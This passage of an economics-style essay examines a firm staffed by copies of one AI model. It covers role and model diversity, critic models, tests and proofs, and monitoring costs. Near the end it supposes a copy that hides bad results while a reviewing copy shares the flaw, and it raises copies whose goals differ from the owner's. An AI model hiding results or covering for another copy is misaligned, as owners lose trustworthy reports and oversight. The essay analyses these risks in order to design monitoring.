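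Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tried giving agents roles, such as a mathematician or a careful logician. With up to 16 agents voting on the answer, the best average accuracy was 65.5% for identical copies and 66.0% for copies with different roles. Mixing three models reached 71.5% without different roles and 76.9% with them. Two agents with different models and roles did at least as well as 16 identical ones. All three models were small, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

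Copies that explore the same ideas also make a poor research team, as Prat's work on teams of searchers would predict. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents proposed ideas and were scored on the estimated number of distinct ones. Increasing the group from three agents to seven lowered the score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

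A defender of Dai's argument can reply that a firm could give copies different evidence instead of relying on role names. For example, one copy could get the drawings of a pump and another the pump's repair records. Yang and colleagues count access to different tools as a source of diversity, but they tested only differences in role and model.

The firm could also train some copies specifically to find faults that the copies producing the work miss. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes work by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working without help, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. The firm would have to check again that such a critic is loyal. The training must also change which faults the critic notices, because a critic that only became more suspicious would reject more good work and still miss the same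 faults.

### Tests and proofs

A test can catch an author's errors without being independent of the author in the way a reviewer must be. If a program should return 12 but returns 15, it fails the test even if a copy reading the code would miss the error. Similarly, a proof checker accepts a step in a mathematical proof only if it follows from the rules, however convincing the step looks to the copies.

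Tests also make it useful to have many attempts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If someone could easily check the answers, one correct model would be enough, even if the other 14 agreed on something else. Copies would benefit in the same way if at least one of them found the right answer.

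However, someone still has to decide what to test. Suppose a customer wants a discount applied before tax, but the copy writing the program thinks the customer means after tax. If another copy writes the test and makes the same mistake, the program will pass. A proof has the same weakness. It can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the customer wanted. Decisions such as whether to open a factory in Poland have no quick test, and the firm may have to wait years for the outside test of profit and loss.

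### When monitoring costs return

Shared errors can make checking for honest mistakes more expensive, although such checking is not an agency cost. Suppose each fault that reaches a customer costs the firm £1,000. The copy in the design example lets 60 faults through. If an outside reviewer would let through 30, the firm should be willing to pay up to £30,000 more for the outsider. The firm can avoid most of that expense if the faults are random slips that a second copy would catch, or if a cheap test finds them.

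The owner still needs monitoring in Jensen and Meckling's sense when she isn't sure that the copies share her goals. A training flaw that makes one copy hide bad results is probably also in the copy that reviews its work, so the reviewer's approval should do little to reassure her. She needs people, a sufficiently different model or a test that the copies can't influence. If she has good evidence that the copies share her goals, she can skip this part of the audit and check only for mistakes.

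Audits are also more informative when the workers are copies of one model. An auditor who catches one employee padding expense claims learns little about the others, but a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. The cost of monitoring therefore need not grow in proportion to the number of copies. It depends more on how many different situations the copies work in, because a copy that behaves well with invoices may still mislead customers.
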